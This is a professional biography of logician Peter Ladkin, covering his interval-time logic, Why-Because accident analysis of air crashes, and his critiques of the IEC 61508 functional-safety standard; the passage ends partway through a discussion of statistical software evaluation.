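# Peter Bernard Ladkin: a professional biography, from logic to system safety and machine learning

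## Education and early work on the logic of time, to 1995

Peter Bernard Ladkin is a logician and computer scientist who studies how complex engineered systems fail, especially aircraft and railways. They took a doctorate in logic at the University of California, Berkeley, and later moved to Bielefeld University in Germany, where their research group, the RVS Group, worked from 1995 until 2017. Their author profile at The Conversation lists them as Professor of Computer Networks and Distributed Systems and as the originator of Why-Because Analysis, which explains an accident as a graph of causal factors. Around 2010, Ladkin began helping to write international standards through the German electrotechnical organisation DKE and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They retired from the university in February 2017 but still publish, lately on machine learning in safety-related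 systems. They also work through a company, Causalis, that advises clients on the causes of accidents.

System safety is the discipline of finding out how an engineered system could cause harm and assuring that it does not. Its basic concept is the hazard, a potential source of harm, such as gas under pressure in a steel tank. Engineers can deal with this hazard by making the walls thicker, or by fitting a sensor and a controller that stop the pump when the pressure climbs too high. The second remedy works only if the sensor, the controller and its software work correctly. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or guidance. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable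 electronic systems, and the definition of "hazard" above comes from it. In a 1998 paper, whose abstract appears in the RVS Group's *Foundations of System Correctness and Failure*, Ladkin uses a simple example to show that some standard engineering definitions of hazard and risk are deficient.

### Education and first posts

In *A short guide, with diversions, for the curious* (1997), an essay on research careers in German universities, Ladkin recalled having school qualifications in mathematics, further mathematics and physics. Ladkin studied at Oxford from 1970 to 1973. In a comparison of three countries' universities, Ladkin (1997) noted that the entire degree depended on seven three-hour written papers, taken within five fixed days at the end of the third year. Neither essay names the subject of that degree. In the guide, Ladkin mentions only "various degrees in mathematics, philosophy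 and logic" and adds, unusually for a professor of computer networks, "I have never even taken a computer-science course of any sort."

In the 1970s, Ladkin joined Berkeley's Group in Logic and the Methodology of Science, an interdisciplinary programme founded by the logician Alfred Tarski. Its students sat examinations in two departments. Ladkin took a one-hour oral in mathematical logic, a six-hour written paper in philosophy (philosophy of science, language and logic) and an examination in algebra, a subject of his choice. The university granted his PhD in December 1987. According to the publication list of the RVS Group, his advisor was the mathematician Ralph McKenzie. The other two readers were the philosopher Ernest Adams and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who much later helped Ladkin with a paper on AI. The examiners included Manuel Blum from computer science and Jack Silver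 from mathematics.

By 1986 Ladkin was publishing from the Kestrel Institute, a research institute in Palo Alto, California, which also issued a technical report he co-wrote, dated 1988. In 1990 the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley published his survey of reasoning with intervals in its report series, but this does not prove that he held a post there. Ladkin also mentions stays of eight to nine months each in Switzerland and France, but gives no dates. For the rest of the years between Kestrel and Bielefeld, the record shows only his publications and co-authors.

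### The thesis: reasoning with stretches of time

People describe events without clock readings all the time: the alarm sounded while the pump was running, the pump stopped before the shift ended. In the early 1980s the computer scientist James Allen devised a calculus that lets a program reason with such statements. It takes intervals, stretches of time with a beginning and an end, as its basic objects. Two intervals can stand to each other in exactly thirteen ways. If A runs from a₁ to a₂ and B from b₁ to b₂, they are these:

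| Relation of A to B | Condition | The same relation from B's side |
|---|---|---|
| before | a₂ < b₁ | after |
| meets | a₂ = b₁ | met by |
| overlaps | a₁ < b₁ < a₂ < b₂ | overlapped by |
| starts | a₁ = b₁ and a₂ < b₂ | started by |
| during | b₁ < a₁ and a₂ < b₂ | contains |
| finishes | b₁ < a₁ and a₂ = b₂ | finished by |
| equals | a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂ | equals |

Six relations with their six converses, plus equality, make thirteen. Exactly one of them holds between any two intervals.

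Inference works by composition, in which the relation of A to B and the relation of B to C limit the possible relations of A to C. Suppose a pump runs (A), an alarm begins at the instant the pump stops (B), and the whole alarm falls inside a work shift (C). Then A meets B, B is during C, and the pump must have stopped inside the shift. If the pump started before the shift did, A overlaps C; if both started together, A starts C; if the pump started later, A is during C. The other ten relations are impossible. A set of possible relations like this one is itself an object of the calculus, and since each of the thirteen relations may be in or out of the set, there are 2¹³, or 8,192, such sets.

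Allen's calculus and its algorithm were practical tools. In his thesis, *The Logic of Time Representation* (1987), Ladkin examined the logic of the calculus. He asked which structures satisfy its rules and whether those rules are enough to prove or disprove every statement in their language. The thesis is about 130 pages long and built largely from six conference papers.

Allen and Hayes, in *A Common-Sense Theory of Time* (1985), had already stated one version of the rules as axioms, using the single relation "meets". For example, "A is before B" means that A meets some interval that meets B. Ladkin, in *Models of Axioms for Time Intervals* (1987), then worked out every structure that satisfies the Allen-Hayes axioms. These structures are exactly those formed from any line of points with no first or last member by counting each pair of distinct points as an interval. So although the axioms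 do not mention points, intervals that obey them behave as if they had endpoints. Ladkin also found that one of the axioms was redundant.

The theorem allows very different kinds of time. On the line of whole numbers, the interval from 3 to 4 contains no smaller interval, while on the line of fractions every interval contains smaller ones. Both lines satisfy the axioms, so the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence "every interval contains another interval". Ladkin gave one further axiom that makes the theory complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. The resulting theory is also countably categorical, meaning that, apart from differences in naming, it has only one countable model, the intervals between rational numbers. The thesis proves the same of a theory called LM, which Ladkin had developed with the mathematician Roger Maddux and which corresponds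 exactly to Allen's calculus.

Completeness guarantees that an answer exists but gives no convenient way to find it. In *Satisfying First-Order Constraints About Time Intervals*, Ladkin (1988) supplied a procedure. Earlier algorithms handled only certain Boolean formulas, which are combinations of "and", "or" and "not". The new one also handled formulas with quantifiers, the phrases "for every interval" and "there is an interval". It works by eliminating the quantifiers. For example, "there is an interval Z such that X meets Z and Z meets Y" is true exactly when X is before Y, so "X is before Y" can replace it. Ladkin proved that every formula of the theory reduces to a quantifier-free one of a restricted form. A program can then check whether a set of requirements is consistent and, if it is, produce intervals that satisfy them.

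In *Primitives and Units for Time Specification* (1986), Ladkin added ordinary dates to the scheme. He wrote each calendar unit as a sequence of whole numbers, so that [1986,3,21] is 21 March 1986 and [1986,3,21,7,30] is the minute that began at 7:30 that morning. Each day meets the next, a week is any run of seven days, and the Mondays are found by counting in sevens from 31 March 1986. A clock reading identifies the short interval in which somebody consulted the clock. The paper connects this with the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart's distinction between time as a moving present and time as a fixed series of dates, since a clock converts "now" into a timestamp.

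Allen's intervals have no gaps, and Ladkin found that too restrictive for computing. A job that the operating system interrupts might run from 9:00 to 10:00 and again from 11:00 to 12:00. A single interval from 9:00 to 12:00 would wrongly show it running at 10:30, while two separate intervals would lose the fact that it was one job. Ladkin therefore treated a union of gapless intervals as one object. Its duration is the total time in the pieces, here two hours, and its diameter is the time from first start to last end, here three. He also added new relations, which can specify whether one process stands in a given relation to another always, meaning in every corresponding pair of pieces, or only sometimes. This makes the algebra much larger, with infinitely many relations compared with 8,192 in Allen's, but Ladkin argued that the additional relations were necessary for describing tasks. In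 his thesis, he tried them out on an example in which concurrent processes are derived from a high-level specification.

### Constraint networks

Ladkin next worked, with Maddux and with the computer scientist Alexander Reinefeld, on a problem that is common in practice. Given a list of intervals and the relations still possible between each pair, the task is to decide whether any single timeline fits them all. Fifty intervals give 1,225 pairs. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method that always reaches an answer is fast on every case.

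The standard first step is path consistency, which repeats the inference about the pump across the whole network. For every three intervals, the program composes the possible relations between the first and second with those between the second and third, then deletes any relation between the first and third that the result rules out. Suppose a witness reports that the pump's run either came before the shift or overlapped it. Composition has left "overlaps", "starts" and "during", so only "overlaps" remains. Each deletion may allow others, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. If some pair has no relation left, the statements contradict each other.

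A network can pass this test, with relations left on every pair, and still have no solution. The test is conclusive when each pair has only one relation left, and for some restricted classes of networks in which pairs have several, but not for the calculus as a whole. Allen had proposed searching through the ways of choosing one relation per pair. Ladkin and Reinefeld's algorithm of 1992 combined the search with the test: the program makes a choice for one pair, immediately runs path consistency over the whole network, and undoes the choice if a contradiction appears. One early deletion can thus rule out many later choices. The efficiency of composition matters a good deal because the program composes relations at every step. A full table for all pairs of the 8,192 relation sets would have about 67 million entries. A table for the thirteen basic relations has only 169, but a program may have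 to look up many of them for one composition. An invited paper of 1997 described the bottlenecks and added new results on speeding up composition.

Ladkin's work with Maddux was more general. Their 1994 article "On Binary Constraint Problems" expressed problems of this type in Tarski's relation algebras, so that one theory covered intervals, points and containment. In Allen's calculus, path-consistency algorithms always terminate, because each pair of intervals starts with at most thirteen possible relations and the program only removes them. But according to the abstract published by the RVS Group, Ladkin and Maddux gave a network of four variables with infinite relations on which no local, iterative algorithm of this kind terminates. They also gave a class of examples over a fixed finite algebra on which all such algorithms need quadratic time, even when run in parallel.

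In 1991, Ladkin and Henry Kautz extended what the networks could express by combining Allen's relations with measured times, so that a single calculation could use both "the alarm was during the shift" and "the alarm lasted under two minutes". In 1996, Ladkin replied to a correction by the logician Antony Galton, conceding that one of the lemmas in his joint work had been true but useless as stated.

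### Concurrent programs

Ladkin had already used interrupted intervals in his thesis to describe processes that run side by side. He and Barbara Simons, a computer scientist at IBM, studied how such processes can deadlock. If process P waits to send a message to Q while Q waits to send one to P, and neither will receive until its own message has gone, both wait for ever. Ladkin and Simons wanted to detect deadlock from the program text, before the program ran.

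The analysis is difficult because a given "send" in the source code can pair with different "receives" as the program runs. Suppose process P sends twice in each cycle of its loop and process Q receives three times in each cycle of its own. P's first send pairs with Q's first receive in P's first cycle, with Q's third receive in the second cycle, and with Q's second receive in the third cycle. For simple processes that loop for ever, Ladkin and Simons showed when a graph of all these pairings can be built from the source code, and how to build it. Deadlock may make the construction impossible, so a compiler can treat a failure to build the graph as a warning of possible deadlock. Their draft monograph of April 1995 extends the analysis from two-process exchanges, in which sender and receiver must both be ready, to delayed messages and to exchanges among several processes.

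Ladkin worked with Stefan Leue, later a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, on message sequence charts. Telecommunications engineers draw these charts with a vertical line for each process and an arrow from one line to another for each message. The charts had an international standard, Z.120, and engineers could read them easily. To define what a chart meant, Ladkin and Leue translated it into a finite state machine in which each state describes the whole system.

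The translation exposed several problems. The standard did not specify which events a chart required to happen eventually and which it only allowed. Its "conditions", labels that join one chart to another, could require a process to store a history of unlimited length if engineers used them without restriction. Some charts also contained a choice between two continuations that no single process could make, which was a serious obstacle to writing the program. Ladkin and Leue proposed to state the missing requirements in temporal logic, and in 1995 and 1996 they translated the charts into Promela, a language whose tools can check such requirements automatically.

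In all of this work Ladkin gave exact meanings to descriptions that their users thought clear, which showed what was missing from them. In October 1994 he did the same for the braking systems of the Airbus A320, which the aircraft's Flight Crew Operating Manual describes in prose. He redrew the description using the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's predicate-action diagrams, which show the states a system can be in and the actions that take it from one to another. To do this, he had to fill gaps in the manual's account.

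## The Bielefeld chair, accident analysis and Causalis, from 1995

In September 1993, before Ladkin redrew the A320's braking system, a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in a fatal accident. This happened partly because its brakes did not respond for several seconds. Ladkin was still using the accident as a textbook example in 2017, and it is the clearest illustration of Why-Because Analysis (WBA), the method they developed at Bielefeld.

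### The chair and the RVS Group

Ladkin held the chair of computer networks and distributed systems in Bielefeld's Faculty of Technology and led the RVS Group there from 1995. The student theses on the group's publication list extend beyond networks and include work on Bluetooth security, electronic cash and a fermentation reactor in the faculty's biotechnology section. Several use the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), in which Leslie Lamport describes a system as a succession of states and of events that change them. Dirk Henkel, for example, proved in TLA that a standard protocol for numbering messages never delivers them out of order or with gaps. Ladkin, Lamport and others used TLA to prove a caching algorithm correct. WBA later took its notions of state and event from TLA.

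Two students were especially important to the work on accidents. Karsten Loer presented WBA and a formal logic for proving its explanations correct in a February 1998 thesis. By that August, Loer had moved to the University of York. In a 2004 diploma thesis, Bernd Sieker improved the software for drawing causal graphs and tried it on the Concorde crash of July 2000. Sieker completed a doctorate on railway operations in 2010 and became one of Ladkin's most frequent co-authors.

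### From manuals to accidents

Ladkin's work on the A320 manual led to a project with Harold Thimbleby of Middlesex University. They designed a language that let a program generate a user manual from a logical specification of the device, so that the manual would match the specification.

Ladkin's interest in accidents grew partly out of the Risks Forum, an online digest on the dangers of computers to the public, to which he contributed regularly for many years. Peter Neumann edited it with the support of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Its readers had been arguing over whether software or design was to blame for the January 1995 crash of the X-31 research plane, and had compared it with the Warsaw crash. Ladkin responded in January 1996 with an essay that clarified the concepts and then listed causal factors for the crashes.

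Ladkin also collected the evidence needed for such arguments. The compendium *Computer-Related Incidents with Commercial Aircraft* put official reports, papers and expert comment on the web, mainly about airliners that pilots control through computers. The RVS Group's entry on the Warsaw accident, for instance, reproduces the Polish accident report with the cockpit voice transcripts and the documentation of the braking system. Newspapers in Sydney and Melbourne were citing the compendium by August 1996.

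The theory took longer to develop. In *Reasons and Causes*, Ladkin (1996) began with a pilot who shoves the throttle levers forward. The shove is the cause and the movement of the levers is the effect. The movement also depends on background conditions, such as nothing having fallen into the groove and jammed the levers. It is harder to decide how far back to trace the causes, since the pilot had a reason for pushing.

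Tense logic, Ladkin's doctoral field, offered one possible answer. It handles statements whose truth changes with time, through operators such as "always", "eventually" and "since", and in September 1996 Ladkin used it to formalise the reasoning in accident analysis. Some computer scientists wanted to go further and treat causation as the operator "leads to", which holds when one thing is always followed, sooner or later, by another. According to the RVS Group's abstracts, Ladkin rejected this. One event can always follow another without being caused by it. The seat-belt sign, for example, comes on before every landing but does not make the aircraft land. Ladkin needed a separate account of causation and found one in the work of the philosopher David Lewis.

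### How Why-Because Analysis works

Lewis held, roughly, that A is a causal factor of B if B would not have happened without A. To make this exact, he compared the actual world with other possible ones. Suppose an office door is open. In the nearest possible world where it is shut, the air moves a little differently and sounds are muffled, but everything else stays the same. A world where somebody else occupies the office is further away, and one where the office is in Ghana is further still.

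Ladkin and Loer (1998), in *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis*, adopted Lewis's formal version. The formula A □→ B means "if A were the case, B would be", and it is true when B holds in all the nearest worlds in which A holds. Lewis's full definition of a causal factor has two parts, A □→ B and ¬A □→ ¬B, where ¬ means "not". When A and B both happened, the nearest world containing A is the actual one, where B also holds. The first part is then automatically true, and the analyst only needs to check the second, that B would not have happened without A. Ladkin and Loer added an axiom that a chain of causal factors must run forward in time. A sequence of events that runs forward in time need not be a chain of causal factors, so the seat-belt sign is no longer a problem.

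The analyst first determines what the accident was. For aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization defines an accident as an occurrence, between boarding for a flight and leaving the aircraft, in which somebody is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft is seriously damaged or goes missing. The analyst also compiles a list of facts, usually between 20 and 150. In *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a 2017 textbook chapter, Ladkin recommends rewriting these in plain, uniform sentences, with one name for each object and one verb for each kind of action. If an investigator writes "impact" on one page and "collision" on the next, the analyst writes "collides" both times.

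The analyst then applies the counterfactual test, working backwards from the accident. For a pair of facts, the analyst asks whether the later one would still have happened if the earlier one had not and everything else had stayed the same. The earlier fact is a necessary causal factor if the answer is "no", but not if it is "yes" or "it could have". The analyst does not need to test every pair. In Ladkin's experience, the number of tests is between two and ten times the number of facts.

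Because this test can only remove factors that do not belong, a second one, the causal completeness test, is needed to detect missing factors. It checks whether the factors found for an event are together enough to bring it about. As a practical standard for machines, Ladkin and Loer required that the facts about the machine's state, together with the assumption that it follows its specification, logically imply the event. For people who act as they should, operating procedures take the place of the specification.

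If procedures required an action and nobody took it, the analyst also lists the omission, as a "non-event". In Ladkin and Loer's example, an airliner landed at Brussels instead of Frankfurt. The crew addressed the Brussels controllers as "Frankfurt" several times, and the controllers never questioned it.

Finally, the analyst draws the Why-Because Graph, with a box for each fact and an arrow from each factor to whatever it helped to cause.

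### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993 the Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, rather fast. The spoilers and reverse thrust took about nine seconds to work, and the wheel brakes about thirteen. The aircraft ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. The first officer died in the impact. A passenger, knocked unconscious and left unnoticed in the cabin, died from the smoke. Many commentators blamed the logic of the braking system, while the Polish investigators gave the pilots' decisions and behaviour as the probable cause.

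Höhl and Ladkin (1997), in *Analysing the 1993 Warsaw Accident With a WB-Graph*, built their graph from the investigators' own report. These are some of its nodes, simplified:

| Event or state | Causal factors |
|---|---|
| The first officer dies | The aircraft hits the earth bank |
| The passenger dies | Smoke fills the cabin; the passenger remains inside |
| The aircraft hits the earth bank | The aircraft overruns the runway; the bank stands in its path |
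| The aircraft overruns the runway | Excessive landing speed; unstabilised approach; delayed braking |
| Spoilers and reverse thrust deploy late | Low weight on the main wheels; the logic of the braking system; a mismatch between the effects of that logic and what the crew expected; the actual landing |
| The runway is very wet | The weather; the water on the runway; the condition of its surface |
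| The bank stands in the aircraft's path | The airport authority built it for radio equipment |

Höhl and Ladkin counted sixteen "source nodes", facts with no further factors behind them, and marked three as doubtful. The investigators left two of the sixteen, the position of the earth bank and the surface of the runway, out of their conclusions, although both appeared in the body of their report. As a result, they made no recommendation about either. Höhl and Ladkin called this a mistake in reasoning. They argued that with a clear area beyond the runway, the overrun might have been an incident without deaths. They also noted, without drawing any conclusion, that the Polish authorities were responsible for the report and controlled both the bank and the runway.

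The bank is a convincing finding because it easily passes the counterfactual test and an airport can move it. Höhl and Ladkin conceded that the aircraft might have broken up and burned for some other reason, but thought this less likely with nothing there to hit. However, their graph could only reorganise what the investigators had written down, so it could reveal a gap between the evidence and the conclusions but not a fact that nobody had recorded.

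An earlier analysis had revealed a similar gap. In *Analysing the Cali Accident With a WB-Graph* (1997), Gerdsmeier, Ladkin and Loer studied the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. Their graph had about sixty nodes. *Accident Reports and Causal Explanation* (1997), a popular account by the same three and Höhl, compares the graph with the official findings. Ten findings stated causally relevant facts, and these matched eighteen nodes. Any short list of findings will leave things out, but a more serious problem is that one finding directly contradicted a causal factor in the graph.

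### Difficult judgements

Some counterfactual questions have no clear answer. The pathologist at Warsaw found that carbon monoxide had killed the passenger, so the question is whether the passenger would have lived without it. For the cabin to contain little carbon monoxide, the fire would have had to be much smaller, which suggests a gentler impact, a shorter overrun and a slower approach. In that case, there might have been no accident. In the 2017 chapter, Ladkin calls the result of the counterfactual test indeterminate and accepts the pathologist's finding instead.

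The test can also give the wrong answer when two factors would each have been enough, as when both the impact and the fire damaged the aircraft. Without the fire, the aircraft would still have been damaged, so the test wrongly excludes the fire as a factor. Ladkin tried adding a separate node for fire damage, but this only moved the problem one step along. The chapter's solution is to recognise such cases in advance and settle them by other means. Here the meaning of the words is enough, since a burning aircraft is by definition being damaged. This works only if the analyst notices that the test does not apply.

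Where to stop the analysis depends partly on its purpose. In the flow chart in the RVS Group's *Perform WBA*, the analyst checks whether the analysis has reached the desired level of detail. Ladkin's chapter adds a check for "hanging root factors", apparent starting points that obviously have causes of their own. The first draft of the Warsaw example, which covers only the deaths and the damage, has four starting points. Three of them, the passenger's injuries and collision with the cabin interior, plainly resulted from hitting the bank, so only the bank collision remains. The chapter leaves the causes of that collision as an exercise.

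Checking for missing arrows takes more work. The example has sixteen facts apart from the accident and its three components, which makes 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairs to check, and only 25 of these possible causal claims hold up. Ladkin suggests comparing only facts that mention the same object. This would have revealed a missing arrow in the draft between the carbon monoxide in the cabin and the passenger's poisoning, but it cannot find missing links between facts with no object in common.

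New evidence can change a graph too. At Cali, the flight recorder showed a 90-second left turn that nobody could explain until investigators decoded the memory of a flight-management computer several months later. Ladkin and Loer could add that explanation without altering the rest of the graph. In other cases a discovery overturns an assumption, and the analyst has to revise earlier reasoning.

Even a complete graph does not show which factor mattered most. Höhl and Ladkin cited John Stuart Mill's view that nobody has the right to single out one condition as the cause. Ladkin made a related point in 2015 about a Patriot missile battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud in 1991. Asked which of two software anomalies had been more significant, he argued that causal analysis alone could not settle the question.

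Ladkin and Loer met the same problem when they considered rules and duties. One crash happened at night, in rain, while the equipment that normally guides aircraft down the glide path was out of service. All three circumstances were causal factors under Lewis's test. But the airline and crew knew before take-off that the equipment was out of service, and the approach procedure allowed for darkness and bad weather. Ladkin and Loer therefore gave human obligations priority in the explanation, but admitted they could not say how reasoning about obligations fitted together with causal reasoning. A defender of the Warsaw investigators could argue the same way, since the earth bank was also a standing feature of the airport. A critic could reply that an explanation can set such a feature aside, but an airport trying to prevent the next accident should not.

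In *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, Ladkin (2005) claimed that WBA is objective in the sense that different groups analysing the same accident should reach more or less the same causal conclusions, apart from differences in how they interpret the list of facts. That is a large exception, because choosing and wording the facts is much of the work. To make the claim testable, Ladkin proposed ways of reducing two graphs to a form that allowed direct comparison.

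### From accidents to designs

WBA explains harm that has already occurred, so Ladkin developed Ontological Hazard Analysis to help designers find hazards in systems that may not exist yet. An ontology is a list of the objects in a system, with their properties and relations. The analyst starts with a coarse description, looks for hazards in it, and then describes the parts and their interactions in increasing detail. According to The Conversation, the aim is a relatively complete hazard analysis in which engineers can trace each safety requirement through the development of the design. The causal part of the method extends the technique used in WBA. In 2005, Jörn Stuphorn, a student in the group, applied the method to a communication system for cars, of the kind that might carry signals to electronic brakes with no mechanical backup. A late message in such a system can be as dangerous as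 one that never arrives. In doctoral work, Sieker applied the method to a procedure for running trains.

### Parliament and the press

In November 1997 Ladkin wrote to the Transport Subcommittee of the UK House of Commons about the new air traffic control centre at Swanwick in southern England. The system was late and had cost more than £350 million. The contractor had it running on about 35 workstations, but the design called for 200. The subcommittee invited Ladkin to give oral evidence in March 1998. It wanted to know how long an audit would take to establish whether the system could ever work, and whether safety required a different supplier for the planned Scottish centre. The Commons published the letter and a further memorandum in its report on air traffic control, and in January 1999 it published a third submission, on the project's costs.

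On 27 June 1999 the *Sunday Times* published an article based on an interview with Ladkin, under the headline "Faulty computers blamed for 'pilot error' jet crashes". Ladkin objected that it seriously misrepresented the interview, but newspapers in Germany and Austria had already repeated the story. The German daily *Bild* printed a correction on 9 July, and the *Sunday Times* printed one on 11 July. The headline shifted the blame from pilots to computers, although Höhl and Ladkin had argued against replacing one simple culprit with another in the case of Warsaw.

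### Causalis and retirement

There are two Causalis companies. The commercial directory CorpSignals gives 28 September 1998 as the founding date of the English one, *Causalis Limited*, and describes its business as engineering and information technology consultancy. It was still active in January 2026, with one employee. The RVS Group calls Causalis a "tech-transfer company", meaning one that brings university research into commercial use. Causalis Limited issued a casebook of WBA exercises in 2005. The RVS Group says it stopped maintaining its compendium of aircraft incidents in 2007 because Causalis had begun to advise clients on the causes of accidents.

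By 2017 the German company, Causalis Ingenieurgesellschaft mbH, was offering an industrial course in WBA with the English company. The German company's founding date is not documented, and neither is Ladkin's part in founding either company. The course has the same difficult first step as the one at Bielefeld, turning a long narrative into a list of facts. University students spent two 90-minute sessions on this step until a program by the computational linguist Dafydd Gibbon cut the time to about an hour. The industrial course allows half an hour to an hour for it.

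Ladkin formally retired from the university in February 2017, and the RVS Group came to an end the same year.

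## Work on the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, from 2009

The committees behind IEC 61508 have to decide in advance how much safety is enough. Ladkin began working with them well before he retired and continued afterwards.

### How the standard works

The IEC published the second edition of the standard's software part on 30 April 2010, replacing the first edition of 1998. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011), a paper for the Ada Connection conference, Ladkin described the standard's approach as novel for its time. Engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong in a system. Under IEC 61508, they estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable.

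For each hazard, such as the gas in the pressurised tank, the engineers estimate the worst harm it could cause and how likely that harm is. If the risk is too high, they add a safety function, such as the automatic pump stop. Suppose the pressure climbs too high about once a year, and a tank burst is acceptable at most once in 500 years. The safety function may then fail on at most one demand in 500.

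Engineers express such a requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL), an idea that Bishop, in *SILs and Software*, traces to guidelines from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. There are four levels, with the bands that Lundteigen and Rausand set out in *Concepts and Requirements*:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
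| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for functions that act occasionally, like the one on the tank, which needs SIL 2. The right-hand column is for functions that act frequently or all the time. Railway signalling often needs SIL 4.

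These figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. Software instead fails when an input exposes a design mistake. IEC 61508 classes such failures as "systematic" and sets no rate for them. Software takes on the SIL of the safety function it serves, and the SIL determines which development techniques the standard recommends or highly recommends. Ladkin thought one could call the result "a triumph of consensus-building in a notoriously fractious engineering discipline", but also an example of what happens when people standardise by consensus while agreeing on little.

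### The committees

SC 65A, an IEC subcommittee for industrial process control, is responsible for the standard. Thirty-one countries took part in 2019 through their national committees. Two international Maintenance Teams work on the standard, one on the general and hardware parts and the other on software. Ladkin explained in *IEC TR 63069* (2019) that the heads of these teams asked the national committees for problems and proposed solutions in early 2017 and received almost 300. The teams write a Committee Draft, and the national committees comment on it and then vote on the revised version.

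The German committee for IEC 61508 is DKE/GK 914, which DIN (2025), the German standards institute, still lists as responsible for the new edition. Ladkin wrote a working paper for GK 914 in October 2009, although the RVS Group's website dates Ladkin's standards work from 2010. The website lists the subjects of this work as system safety, reliability and electrotechnical terminology. By 2011 Ladkin was also holding discussions with AK 914.0.3, an associated German group on safe software. Other people chaired GK 914 and AK 914.0.3.

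Ladkin was a member of an IEC Maintenance Team by May 2016. That year they proposed and chaired a German committee on the statistical evaluation of software, which broke up. They later led the IEC project team for a specification on formal methods, and in 2022 they were chairing the German committee on human factors in functional safety. From December 2019 they did less work for the Maintenance Teams because they disliked the handling of cybersecurity.

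### A number for software

Ladkin's first documented objection concerned the missing failure rate for software. It began as two notes to a mailing list in May 2009, became the working paper for GK 914, and appeared in 2013 as *IEC 61508 Case Study*.

In this fictional case, drones guard a plant that stores dangerous biological material in the middle of a city. Each drone has three radio altimeters, which measure its height above the ground, and software that takes a majority vote among them. A broken altimeter usually reads zero. If the software uses the broken one's reading instead of that of the two that work, the drone throttles back as if it were landing and drifts down onto a house.

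The plant will run for about 200,000 hours, and the neighbours will accept the drones if an accident is less likely than not. Ladkin divides one half by 200,000 and gets a limit of 2.5 accidents per million hours. Wrong votes by the software can cause an accident, so their rate must also stay below this limit. Each altimeter fails about once in 100,000 hours, so the software faces roughly three disagreements in that time. The characters first conclude that it must decide 96% of them correctly, and later discover that they needed 99%.

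The developer can truthfully say that experienced people wrote the software in SPARK, a programming language with tools for proving that programs behave as intended. The plant's owner argues that this satisfies IEC 61508. The regulator refuses approval without a figure, and the dispute goes to court. Ladkin leaves the verdict to the reader, but *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies* (2013) concludes that software generally inherits a numerical requirement and complains of "a culture of denial" about it. *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (2016) reaches a similar view from the wording of the standard. After a few hours' work, Ladkin decided that a software safety requirement had to mean a given reliability, stated with a given confidence.

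The standard's defenders have a good reason for leaving the number out, since engineers usually cannot measure it. Ladkin accepted this. He thought the best available methods could show that software met the equivalent of SIL 1, but that anything higher required showing that the software was perfect, which was feasible only for simple programs. Even so, there is still a risk that the drone will land on the house.

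### Methods and results

Without a number, an assessor must rely on how the developers worked. In a 2011 paper, Ladkin objected that nobody had reliably shown that a given process causes good software. Much depends on how well people carry out the process.

The main example was the standard's entry for "Formal Methods". There are hundreds of these mathematical and logical techniques for specifying and checking systems, but the standard treated them as one. If a summer intern used a theorem prover to show that a design met its requirements, the developer could tick the box for formal methods, even if the intern had misstated the requirements, misused the prover or checked a design that differed from the real one.

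Ladkin listed 26 specific uses of formal methods that were ready for routine work, so that an assessor could ask about each. They also proposed that developers demonstrate each of the following:

- The requirements are unambiguous, consistent and, as far as their language allows, complete.
- The design fulfils the requirements.
- The source code, which programmers write or generate, fulfils the design.
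- The object code, which the processor runs, fulfils the source code.
- Run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, cannot contribute to a dangerous failure.

Ladkin had only a partial answer for testing. In 1986 they had written a program for calculating with time intervals, testing each function as they wrote it. A colleague who did not know the code then spent two hours putting the system together and found one missed case. Ladkin was convinced that such testing was essential, but could not say precisely what it proved and so could not write a rule for it.

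The 2013 white paper extended the criticism to the SIL tables. Ladkin argued that good methods for writing software are good at every level, so it makes no sense to recommend more rigour at SIL 4 than at SIL 1. A project manager might reply that rigour costs money and should be concentrated where failure would do the most harm. Ladkin accepted that engineers need some way to mark how critical a component is, and thought that SILs were too entrenched to remove and that trying might do more harm than good.

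The second edition also grades software by "systematic capability", roughly according to how many of the recommended techniques its developers used. Ladkin (2020) thought the general idea "sort of right", since software written and compiled with verified tools deserves more trust than code from an unsupervised contractor. But he found the standard's treatment "check-boxy", because its questions covered only whether developers had used a technique, not how or why.

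### Evidence from operation

Developers often want to reuse software that has run for years without trouble. IEC 61508 allows this for software that is "proven in use", and Annex D of Part 7 gives four and a half pages of guidance on the statistics. In 2010 the engineer Rolf Spiker asked about the annex on behalf of a client. Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University London, decided the annex needed replacing and published their material as *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015).

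Probability applies to software because the inputs are random, even though the same program given the same input should produce the same result. In the urn model, each possible input is a ball, marked according to whether the program handles it correctly. The marks never change, but nobody knows which ball will come next. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin declined to endorse IEC 61508's sharp distinction between random and systematic failures.

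If software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A developer who wants to claim SIL 3 for a continuous function must show that the rate is below one failure in ten million hours, or λ = 10⁻⁷. At exactly that rate, the probability of 30 million hours without a failure would be e⁻³, or about 5%. Worse software would be even less likely to run that long without failing, so 30 million failure-free hours support the claim with 95% confidence.

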